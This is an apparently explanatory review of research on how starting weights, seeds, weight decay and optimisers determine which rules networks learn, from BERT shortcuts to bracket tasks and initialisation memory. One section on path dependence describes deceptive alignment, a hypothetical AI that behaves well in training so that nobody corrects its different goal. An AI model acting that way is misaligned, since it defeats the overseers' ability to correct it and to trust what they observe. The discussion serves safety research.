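Permutation symmetry leaves no such quantity, because nobody can swap two neurons by an infinitesimal amount.

A hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has 1,000 preserved quantities, one for each neuron. Each is the squared length of the neuron's incoming weights, including the bias, minus the squared length of its outgoing weights. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, and this symmetry preserves a matrix of quantities. For a plain head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, that matrix has 2,080 separate values, all set by the random starting weights. Real training gradually changes these quantities because it takes finite, noisy steps and often uses weight decay.

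### The balance between layers

A preserved quantity can affect the function a network learns, as the minimal model in Kunin's talk, a single linear neuron, shows. The neuron computes a·(w·x), with incoming weights w = (w_1, w_2) and outgoing weight a. At each of the three starts in the table, it computes the same function, x_1. It then trains by gradient flow on the single example x = (1, 1) with target 2.

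| Start | Learned function | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10, w = (0.1, 0) | 1.50x_1 + 0.50x_2 | 0.50 |
| a = 1, w = (1, 0) | 1.65x_1 + 0.35x_2 | 0.35 |
| a = 0.1, w = (10, 0) | 2.00x_1 + 0.00x_2 | 0.00 |

The gradient for w is scaled by a, and the gradient for a depends on w. With a = 10, nearly all the learning happens in the incoming weights, which turn towards the training input and start responding to x_2. With a = 0.1, nearly all of it happens in the outgoing weight, so the neuron amplifies the feature it already has. If more data then forced this neuron to respond to x_2, it would have to turn a weight vector of length 10 using gradients scaled by the small factor a, so the large change in the kernel would come late.

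The top and bottom starts in the table also have the same overall size, so size and initial function together are not enough to predict what training will do.

In Woodworth and colleagues' model, the relative size of the starting weights has less effect on the solution as all the starting weights shrink. In the earlier example with x = (2, 1), suppose the weights behind the second coefficient start twice as large as those behind the first. With a very large α, the lazy case, this changes the solution from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.5, 1.0). As α goes to zero, the solution still approaches (1, 0).

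They saw the same thing in a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units, trained to pass through a few points on a graph. With small starting weights, the network joined the points with straight lines, whatever the balance between its two layers. With large ones, it produced smooth curves whose shape depended on that balance. But Bantzis and colleagues' ReLU networks also started with small weights and left the first saddle in directions that corresponded to different functions, so the small-weight result does not extend to every network.

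Two papers from 2024 worked out the effect of balance in more detail. Kunin and colleagues, in *Get Rich Quick*, solved the one-neuron model exactly. They reported that in linear networks features change quickly only if the layers start in balance, whereas in ReLU networks an imbalance that makes the early layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. Dominé and colleagues, in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived exact solutions for a family of two-layer linear networks and showed how imbalance moves training between the lazy and rich regimes. Related work by Jarvis and colleagues used a two-neuron student whose outgoing weights determined whether it specialised.

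### Memorising or composing

The examples so far concern sums and curves. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether the scale of the starting weights also affects whether a transformer learns a rule it can apply to new combinations.

Each input is a sequence of nine tokens. Four tokens stand for operations: 1 means add 5, 2 means add 1, 3 means subtract 2, and 4 means subtract 8. Each sequence contains a number followed by two of these operation tokens, and the rest is filler. The correct output applies the two operations in turn, so 23 followed by 1 and 2 gives 29.

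Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of operations with correct answers. It also included (3, 4) with a deliberately wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and left out (4, 3). A transformer that has learned the separate operations should answer x − 10 for (4, 3), while one that treats the pair as a reordered copy of (3, 4) should answer x − 6. If (3, 4) had kept its correct answer, both strategies would give x − 10.

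The researchers drew each layer's starting weights with standard deviation (1/d)^γ, where d is the layer's number of inputs, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. Two-layer transformers with γ = 0.5 copied the answer for (3, 4), while those with γ = 0.8 composed the operations. When starting weights were still larger than at γ = 0.5, deeper transformers did poorly even on new examples of the pairs they had trained on. Models with the architecture of GPT-2, an older language model with several heads per layer, showed the same trend over four runs.

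The accuracies in the main comparison are optimistic because, for each seed, the researchers trained at nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. They then averaged these over three seeds. The results therefore show which solution a network can reach from a given starting scale with a well-chosen learning rate, but not how often it would reach it.

The networks' internal workings support this interpretation. In the copying transformers, the first attention layer merged the two operation tokens and the second brought in the number, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) had almost the same internal representation. In the composing transformers, the first layer carried the number to each operation token separately, and the second combined the results. The composing networks' query weights also clustered in a few directions, a pattern called condensation, which resembles the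 low effective width that Zhang, Saxe and Latham found in networks with small starting weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose that a network with small weights adds complexity only as needed and so finds the simpler solution, which here is composing. It requires four operations, while treating reordered pairs as the same requires ten separate mappings. The clustering fits this explanation but does not establish what caused the composing.

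#### Follow-up experiments

A later paper by the same group, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), removed the misleading pair and held out both orders of the last two operations. It varied weight decay as well as the starting scale. As the starting weights shrank, the networks went from memorising individual examples, to handling new examples of familiar pairs only, to handling the unseen pairs too. In the middle range, networks with smaller starting weights usually gave the same answer for both unseen orders, even if it was wrong, while those with larger ones often gave two different answers. Stronger weight decay shifted the results in the same direction as smaller starting weights.

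The group also tried less artificial tasks. They trained an image generator on only four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size. When asked for a small red circle, which it had not seen, it drew a triangle if it had started from the default weights and a circle if it had started from smaller ones. On COGS, a test of sentence interpretation, networks with small and large starting weights both scored over 99% on familiar sentence structures, but the network with small starting weights did much better on unfamiliar ones. The two networks also differed in weight decay, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the starting scale. Versions of GPT-2 Medium trained on 40 billion tokens of code, or of code and Wikipedia, predicted text better when they started from smaller weights, but this measures ordinary prediction, not composition. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates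 Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) applies the same two controls, starting scale and weight decay, to the pre-training of language models.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, challenges the advice that smaller is better. In this version of the task there are 16 symbols and eight operations, each a random reshuffling of the symbols. A small two-layer transformer trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and then faced the other 19. Ali measured the starting scale as a multiple of the conventional 1/√d. At a multiple of 1.1, all 12 seeds reached at least 84% accuracy on the unseen pairs. At 0.5, only 8 of the 12 got above 50%. Without weight decay, no starting scale worked, and accuracy stayed between 13% and 17%. (Ali calls this chance level, although a random guess among 16 symbols would be right about 6% of the time.)

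On the same measure, in the 2024 experiment the two-layer transformers that composed started at about a sixth of the conventional size, and those that copied started at the conventional size. The tasks differ, but training time may explain part of the conflict. In Ali's simplified theory, a network can memorise each pair in a single matrix, which it learns at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting scale. Composing needs the product of two matrices, and each one's gradient contains the other, so the product's early growth rate is proportional to the square of the starting scale. A network that starts too small may not learn to compose before training ends. Ali's runs lasted 15,000 to 20,000 steps, while the 2024 experiment's settings work out to about 92,000. Nobody has tested whether Ali's failed runs would succeed with more time.

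Ali also varied when weight decay was active, using starting weights scaled by a multiple of 0.8. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 91% with weight decay throughout, 93% with stronger weight decay only in the second quarter of training, and 15% with it only in the first quarter, which was no better than with none. Each figure averages three seeds. For weight decay only in the last quarter, the paper's introduction gives 15% but its results section gives 74%. The higher figure would count against Ali's theory, which predicts that weight decay has no effect once a network has settled on memorising.

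## From 2019: runs that fit the same data but follow different rules

A researcher can choose the scale of the initial weights to favour one rule over another. But even with the scale and the rest of the training setup fixed, the random seed can affect which rule a network learns, and an ordinary test may not reveal the difference.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. The task is to determine whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They started every run from BERT's published weights, added a small classifier with random weights, and trained the whole network. Only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples varied between runs. The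 classifier has about 2,300 weights, compared with roughly 110 million in BERT itself.

On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. On 72% of the 9,815 pairs, either all 100 runs were right or all 100 were wrong.

The researchers then used HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made of the same words. This fails for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. Guessing would give 50%, so most runs relied on the shortcut much of the time. On pairs that swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

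Other failures hardly depended on the seed. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers." HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts, which assume that a premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words or any complete phrase or clause inside it. On examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, the best runs scored only 14% and 24% respectively. The seed therefore affected how much a model relied on one shortcut, but nearly all the models relied heavily on the others.

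McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima, so small details of training determine which one a network reaches. They expect that repeating BERT's original training with new seeds would produce even more variation. Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite one in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables, and most failed on new combinations while a few succeeded. The BERT result showed that this also happens with natural sentences that nobody had selected for ambiguity.

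Fine-tuning can also be unstable on ordinary test data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test scores was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model, the size McCoy and colleagues used, and 2.24 for the larger one. Some of that variation came from which examples happened to be in the test set. After correcting for this, he estimated standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08, so the smaller model's runs were almost equally good, but some of the larger model's runs were much better than others.

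### Separate groups of runs

McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used them to test whether runs with different shortcuts end up in different regions of weight space. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI data along straight lines between the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap pairs, including lines between models in the same group. The loss stayed low within each group but rose to a barrier between the two groups.

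To sort all the models into groups, Juneja and colleagues measured the separation between two models by the largest barrier on any part of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. The usual barrier is measured only from the two ends of the line, so it can miss a bump in the middle. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends, dips to 0.30 a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and rises to 0.45 halfway. The usual barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50, but the convexity gap is 0.15 because the loss rises by that much between the two dips.

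A clustering algorithm that used only these gaps, measured on ordinary data, produced two groups. A model's group predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap pairs much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. (Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around a solution, and researchers have often linked it to generalisation.)

Neither group had learned the task correctly. The larger group relied less on the word-overlap shortcut, but it tended to treat a premise as implying any complete phrase or clause inside it. This second shortcut requires some sensitivity to grammar. The smaller group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words.

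Juneja and colleagues also found groups among models trained to recognise duplicate questions, and the groups again predicted how the models handled changes in word order. Saved checkpoints from these runs showed that models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those near the centre of either group moved further in. More training would therefore not have moved the typical model out of the weaker group, and its early position partly predicted its final behaviour. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, unusual runs were extremely rare.

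The order of the units is less likely to explain these barriers than barriers between runs that started from different weights, because every run here started from the same BERT weights. The researchers also searched for a better alignment of the neurons within each attention head and found none better than the original order, although they may have missed one. A more serious problem is that the groups also differed in their accuracy on ordinary MNLI data, so the barriers may partly reflect this difference and not just the choice of shortcut.

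### Counting or nesting brackets

Nobody can list all the rules that fit a training set of natural sentences. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a task with two known rules. A transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

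The sequence (()) satisfies both rules, )) satisfies neither, and ))(( satisfies only the counting rule. The training data contained only the first two kinds, so either rule would give perfect answers on it. The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 sequences of the third kind. Answering true to all of these indicates the counting rule, and answering false to all of them indicates the nesting rule.

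They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three settings of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences like those in the training data, but they behaved very differently on the third kind:

| Layers | Always counted | Followed nesting at least 90% of the time | Used only the first bracket | Other |
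|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |
| All | 66 | 28 | 18 | 158 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. Their plots show clusters, but by these strict standards most runs belong to none of the three named groups. Only three runs followed the nesting rule on every test sequence. Under a looser standard, which also requires the behaviour to have settled before training ended, 53% of the runs were within 20 percentage points of one rule or the other.

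The 18 networks in the third group answered true if the sequence began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. On the ordinary data, this shortcut would be right about every true sequence and half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. The networks scored at least 99% on that data, so they must have used a better rule there and the shortcut only on unfamiliar sequences. Many other one-layer networks seemed to use the shortcut for a while during training and then stop. The researchers suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the network had learned to suppress it on familiar data. All 18 networks trained without weight decay.

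#### Two kinds of seed

For each combination of settings, Li and colleagues used every pairing of five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data order, so they could change one while holding the other fixed. They compared the highest and lowest accuracy, measured by the nesting rule, among runs that differed in only one kind of seed. To make the comparison fair, they used three seeds of each kind.

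Starting weights and data order had about equally large effects. Either one often changed the accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest difference was more than 90 points, enough to move a network most of the way from one rule to the other. The language-model experiments also found that the two kinds of seed had similar effects on final loss, but those effects were tiny.

Depth and weight decay also affected which rule a network learned, but the number of heads made no significant difference. One-layer networks never learned to nest, and two-layer networks tended towards nesting more than three-layer ones did. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting, so neither rule was simpler for every network.

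#### Telling the rules apart from inside

Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's internal activity on ordinary data shows which rule it will follow on unfamiliar data. In some networks, an attention head treated positions differently when the closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head answered more than half of the unfamiliar sequences according to the nesting rule. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had such a head.

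But the heads were not always responsible for the nesting behaviour. When the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, some networks followed the nesting rule less closely, while others, which had a different type of tracking head, followed it more closely. Networks with this second type of head tended to follow the nesting rule even though the heads interfered with it. The intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average, so testing on familiar data alone would not have revealed most of these effects.

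### Architecture and starting weights

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. Every LSTM that mastered the ordinary data scored above 60% by the nesting rule on the unfamiliar sequences, and none learned to count. Both architectures started from ordinary random weights, so this comparison doesn't show that architecture alone determines which rules a network prefers.

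In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks* (2025), Bencomo and colleagues separated the influence of architecture from that of initial weights. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems to find starting weights that let it learn new problems of the same kind quickly. They did this for 430 models on three types of task, using four architectures: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

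Suitable starting weights greatly reduced the differences in performance between architectures, and sometimes removed them. Where differences remained, the architectures that did well from ordinary starting weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning. All four architectures did poorly on problems very different from those used to find the starting weights.

Some of what looks like a bias of the architecture may therefore come from the architecture combined with random starting weights. The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the seed, because meta-learning puts information from many earlier problems into the starting weights, while a new seed only draws another random set from the same distribution.

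### Seeds in pre-training

The BERT runs all shared one pre-trained model, and the bracket networks were tiny, so neither tested how the seed affects a language model's full training, which takes much more computation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 new models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with five existing models, these gave ten seeds per size. All the models trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of English text, but each seed had different starting weights and a different arrangement of the text.

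The researchers describe the training as largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and their internal representations of grammar and meaning developed at similar times. Only in two of the ten runs at the largest size did the loss spike and performance fall sharply.

Similar accuracy again hid many differences in individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

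κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between seeds settled at a κ of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models would agree by chance 25% of the time, so a κ of 0.5 would mean agreement on 62.5% of questions. The fine-tuned BERT models agreed 93.1% of the time on three roughly equally common labels, which gives a κ of about 0.9. The comparison is rough because small language models are often close to guessing on these tests, and two models that guess will often disagree even if they have learned the same things.

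The two bad runs were hard to identify in advance. Statistics computed from their weights began to look unusual long before their test scores fell, but the researchers needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. They also changed the starting weights and the arrangement of the text together, so the runs do not separate the two effects. PolyPythias does not conflict with the BERT result, because its tests mostly measured ordinary performance, and the BERT models also looked stable until McCoy and colleagues tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

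#### Capabilities that only some runs acquire

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for abilities that depend on the seed. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well, others failed, and few fell in between.

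This could explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers have reported as models grow. Suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 5%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average over many seeds rises gently, from 35% to 50%, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 80%. Someone who trains a single model at each size may see the same jump. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models, where a plot of performance against size could look smooth or abrupt depending on the seed. Reusing a seed number at different sizes does not help, because the starting weights have no meaningful relation to one another.

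Some size thresholds were real. With a single layer, no run could add the longer numbers, however wide the network was. With eight heads per layer, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs didn't succeed until the network was considerably deeper, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the largest loss on any token in the answer, which changes smoothly. They checked this because the original scoring counts an answer with a single wrong digit as a complete failure, which could have produced the two clusters.

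Training large models from hundreds of seeds would have cost too much, so the researchers gave two pre-trained Qwen2.5 models new random weights in their last attention layer and output layer. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, repeating this 80 times for each proportion of exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 copies scored around the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no group near zero at 10%.

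Since guessing gives 25%, the split was mainly between models that answered in the multiple-choice format and models that did not, so it is weak evidence of how much they knew. The copies also shared most of their starting weights, so they were not independent training runs. Still, both experiments suggest that seeds matter most near the point where a model becomes able to learn something, and that more data or a larger model can then make learning it reliable. Bigger models may therefore depend less on the seed for any one ability, but they will have new abilities near that point.

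### Path dependence

Path dependence is how much a trained model's behaviour depends on the details of the training run. When it is high, small changes to training can alter how the final model generalises. The order of learning then matters, because a feature learned early can fit the data well enough that the network never learns an alternative. When path dependence is low, training produces much the same model regardless of these details.

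AI safety researchers care about this because training data might fit more than one goal, just as the bracket data fitted more than one rule. One system might behave well during training because it accepts correction from people. Another might have a different goal and behave well so that nobody changes it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Both systems could do the same thing on every training example.

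High path dependence would make early checks more useful. Developers could examine a system partway through training, while it is simpler and easier to understand, and have some confidence that what they found would last. They could also try to steer it at that stage. But two companies using almost the same training process could produce systems with different goals, and a good result from one run would be weaker evidence about the next.

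With low path dependence, results would be more consistent between companies, but a late reorganisation of the network could make an early check worthless. Researchers could instead try to predict the result from general tendencies of training, such as a bias towards simple solutions, without following training step by step.

Comparing seeds measures only part of path dependence. Suppose every run learns feature A before feature B, and learning A removes any pressure to learn B. All the seeds would then give the same result, but changing the data so that B was easier to learn first could alter every run. Consistent results across seeds are therefore weaker evidence of low path dependence than they seem. The starting scale may also cause path dependence, and researchers can measure its lasting effect on test accuracy, which is called initialisation memory.

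The seed studies found different degrees of path dependence in different networks. The fine-tuned BERT models come closest to high path dependence, since some runs settled early into groups that further training did not change. The PolyPythias models look much less path-dependent on ordinary benchmarks. None of these experiments examined a system's goals, so applying their results to deceptive alignment requires assuming that goals behave like rules for brackets or sentence pairs.

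### The argument from volume

There is a general argument for expecting low path dependence. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data, but some functions account for more of these settings than others. If simple functions that generalise well account for nearly all of them, almost any method of fitting the data will find such a function, whatever route it takes.

Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For functions that fit the training data, they estimated how often stochastic gradient descent arrives at each one from random starting weights. They compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is its share of the randomly drawn weights that fit the data. The two probabilities were closely related across several standard networks and datasets, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most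 of both. They concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the preference for simple functions, although they found smaller effects that depend on the optimiser.

Chiang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that explaining why networks generalise does not require gradient descent to have any special preference. Their simplest alternative to gradient descent is to guess weights at random until one set fits the data, which is practical only for small problems.

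#### Why good fits can outnumber bad ones

Suppose each weight in a network can take q different values, and that setting k of the weights to particular values is enough to make the network compute the correct function, whatever the other weights are. A random draw of all the weights then gives the correct function with probability at least q^(−k).

A bad function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets all n training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Bad fits are therefore rare compared with good ones when εn is much larger than k·ln q. With k = 100, q = 10 and 10,000 examples, k·ln q is about 230. For functions that are wrong at least 3% of the time, εn is at least 300, and those that fit the training data are on average less than 10^−30 times as common as correct fits. The total number of weights does not appear in the calculation, so a network can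 have far more weights than examples and still generalise.

This version assumes that weights come from a fixed list of values. With continuous weights, the chance of drawing any exact value is zero, so the function must stay correct when its weights change slightly. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for deep ReLU networks. It assumes that weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the data, and that a small network of width w and depth d could produce the right answers. If the full network has width W and depth D, the error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and some constants.

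A layer of W units has about W² weights, but only around wW of them, those feeding the w units that compute the output, need to stay near particular values. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, that is about 1% of the layer's weights. The result also holds, with a weaker bound, when some training labels are wrong.

#### What the seed studies add

The ordinary test results fit the argument well. All 100 BERT models had almost the same accuracy on MNLI, and all 270 bracket transformers reached at least 99% on sequences like those they were trained on.

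It is much weaker out of distribution. Madhow and Wang's bound covers only new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. On that distribution, the counting and nesting rules are both always right, so ε is zero for each in the calculation above. More examples of the same kind would not favour either rule. One rule could still occupy more volume than the other, but the theorem does not determine which. Experiments have a similar limit, because researchers can compare functions only on a finite set of inputs. Two networks that agree on all of those inputs are counted as computing the same function, even if they would disagree on others.

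Differences between seeds alone do not refute the argument. If counting made up 70% of the volume of good fits and nesting 30%, drawing weights at random would also produce both rules, in those proportions. The disagreement is about whether gradient descent finds the rules in proportion to their volume. Settling this for the brackets would require estimating each rule's volume and comparing it with how often training finds that rule, which Li and colleagues did not do.

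Some evidence suggests that the route training takes matters. The first-bracket shortcut seems to be left over from an early stage of training, and the fine-tuned models near the centre of Juneja and colleagues' groups became more firmly settled as training went on. But both observations are consistent with volume having most of the influence and the route a smaller one, as Mingard and colleagues found on ordinary data.

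### Reaching rare outcomes on purpose

Even if the volume argument is right about ordinary training, rare outcomes may not be hard to reach deliberately. Random runs will almost never find a solution that occupies a millionth of the volume, but a developer could aim for it by changing the training data, adding a term to the loss or editing the weights.

As an example, Juneja and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Huang, Emam and colleagues trained networks to fit their training images but get test images wrong. The networks reached these solutions, which lie in very sharp minima, only because the training objective included the wrong answers. Ordinary training from a new seed would be very unlikely to reach them.

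Much milder changes can also shift the result. Nearly all the smaller Qwen models failed when exam questions made up 5% of the data, but they consistently used the right format when Zhao and colleagues raised that share to over 20%. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding examples of the sentence structures that their models misread. The 100 failures on passive sentences are therefore good evidence of what that training recipe produces, but weak evidence of what BERT could learn from slightly different data.

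This matters for AI safety because developers may be able to produce a desirable behaviour that random seeds rarely produce, and someone else may be able to produce a harmful one. Neither change is certain to last. If the new solution lies in a small or sharp region, noise or weight decay in later training could move the network out of it.

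## From 2020: what noise, weight decay and the optimiser erase

Noise and weight decay can also erase traces of the starting weights. Gradient flow preserves certain quantities, such as the difference between the squared norms of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In 2020, Daniel Kunin and colleagues studied how these quantities drift or decay in real training. If the starting weights affect the final network through these quantities, that effect should fade as the quantities change.

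### How a preserved quantity decays

The smallest two-layer linear network has one hidden unit and computes u·v·x. Gradient flow preserves D = u² − v². Weight decay of strength λ adds a term to each equation:

du/dt = −∂L/∂u − λu and dv/dt = −∂L/∂v − λv.

The rate of change of D is 2u·du/dt − 2v·dv/dt, which equals

−2(u·∂L/∂u − v·∂L/∂v) − 2λ(u² − v²).

The first bracket is zero because of the rescaling symmetry, whatever the data. That leaves dD/dt = −2λD, so

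D(t) = D(0)·exp(−2λt).

The time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.1, D halves about every 6,900 steps. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues prove the same law for linear networks of any width and depth, where each hidden layer has its own matrix D.

Without weight decay, D still changes because the steps are finite. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv, one step of size η multiplies D by 1 − η²g². The terms proportional to η cancel, so the change is tiny when the steps are small.

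Das and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (uv − 1)², starting from u = 1 and v = 6, where D = −35. After 20 steps, D was still close to −35 with a step size of 0.01, but about −3 with a step size of 0.04. Once the network fits the target, g is zero, so D stops changing. But when they made the target cycle through 0, 1 and 2, as if each batch had a slightly different target, g kept moving away from zero and D eventually fell to about zero at both step sizes.

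Adam scales each weight's step separately, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel and D can change much faster, though it doesn't always reach zero. With the fixed target, Adam moved D only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished, while with the changing target D again reached about zero. In wider networks, finite steps can also push quantities like D away from zero, so the algebra gives the speed of the change but not always its direction.

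### Initialisation memory

Das and colleagues then measured how much of the starting scale's effect survives in image networks. They average test accuracy over several seeds at each starting scale, and define initialisation memory as the highest average minus the lowest.

In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-9, a network with 6.6 million weights, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They combined 25 starting scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a conventional one, with five optimisers and five batch sizes, and ran each combination with ten seeds, for 6,250 runs in all. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a step size that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

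At a batch size of 128, plain SGD (stochastic gradient descent) reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points before rounding. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon (a newer optimiser). Adam had no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its small spread.

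These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals to a standard size. Making a kernel's weights 25 times larger hardly changes what it contributes at the start of training, but it makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each SGD step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. This probably helps explain why SGD did worse from large weights, since it could fit the training data while its kernels changed little, much as in lazy training.

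More training did not seem to help. When Das and colleagues ran SGD for 5,000 epochs with a constant step size, the spread at a batch size of 128 was still about 26 points. However, they used only one seed and measured accuracy at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-back images. In the 300-epoch runs at this batch size, that checkpoint came by about epoch 60 on average, so the longer runs may have added nothing to the comparison. The 300-epoch runs are stronger evidence because, at their final epoch, SGD's accuracy on held-back images still differed by 24 points between the smallest and largest scales, compared with 2 points for Adam.

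Other changes to the recipe did reduce SGD's spread:

- Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, cut it from 22.8 to 10.9 points at a batch size of 16, but barely changed it at 128.
- Randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut it to 8.3 points at a batch size of 16 and 18.9 at 128.
- A step size of 0.01 cut it to 9.7 points at a batch size of 16 but only to 23.8 at 128.
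- The same larger step size with an L2 penalty of 0.01 cut it to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. (An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the loss, and acts as weight decay in SGD.)

A standard tuned recipe, with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered images, reached 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest scale at a batch size of 128. The researchers did not test the scales in between. At a batch size of 16, training was unstable and some seeds never fully recovered from a bad first epoch.

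The spread was 24.2 points for a 56-layer network and 20.4 for a 110-layer one, but these deeper networks also failed to fit the training data at large scales. The 56-layer network reached only 61% training accuracy at the largest scale, so its spread partly reflects how hard it was to train.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong unit for measuring how fast a network forgets its start. They propose three clocks instead, each a sum over all the training steps:

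- (1/b)·Σ η², where b is the batch size, measures the accumulated effect of batch noise in SGD.
- λ·Σ η measures the accumulated shrinkage from weight decay. At a value of 1, weight decay alone would have reduced D to about 14% of its starting value, and at 5 to less than 0.01%.
- Σ η measures the accumulated change that Adam and similar optimisers can make by scaling each weight's step separately.

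The noise clock explains why extra epochs might achieve so little. At a batch size of 128 and a step size of 0.001, it reaches 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. A step size ten times larger advances it a hundred times faster. The table compares this clock with the spread for SGD runs without momentum or weight decay. It treats the step size as constant, as Das and colleagues do in their estimates.

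| Batch size | Step size | Epochs | Noise clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as the clock value increases, mostly between 0.8 and 5. The weight-decay clock tracks the spread about as well. At a batch size of 128, a step size of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 gave a clock value of 0.94 and a spread of 17.4 points. Swapping the step size and penalty gave the same clock value and a spread of 18.5 points. With the step size at 0.01, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.005 increased the clock value to 4.7 and reduced the spread to 0.9 points. Most of the runs with larger steps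 or a penalty used only one seed.

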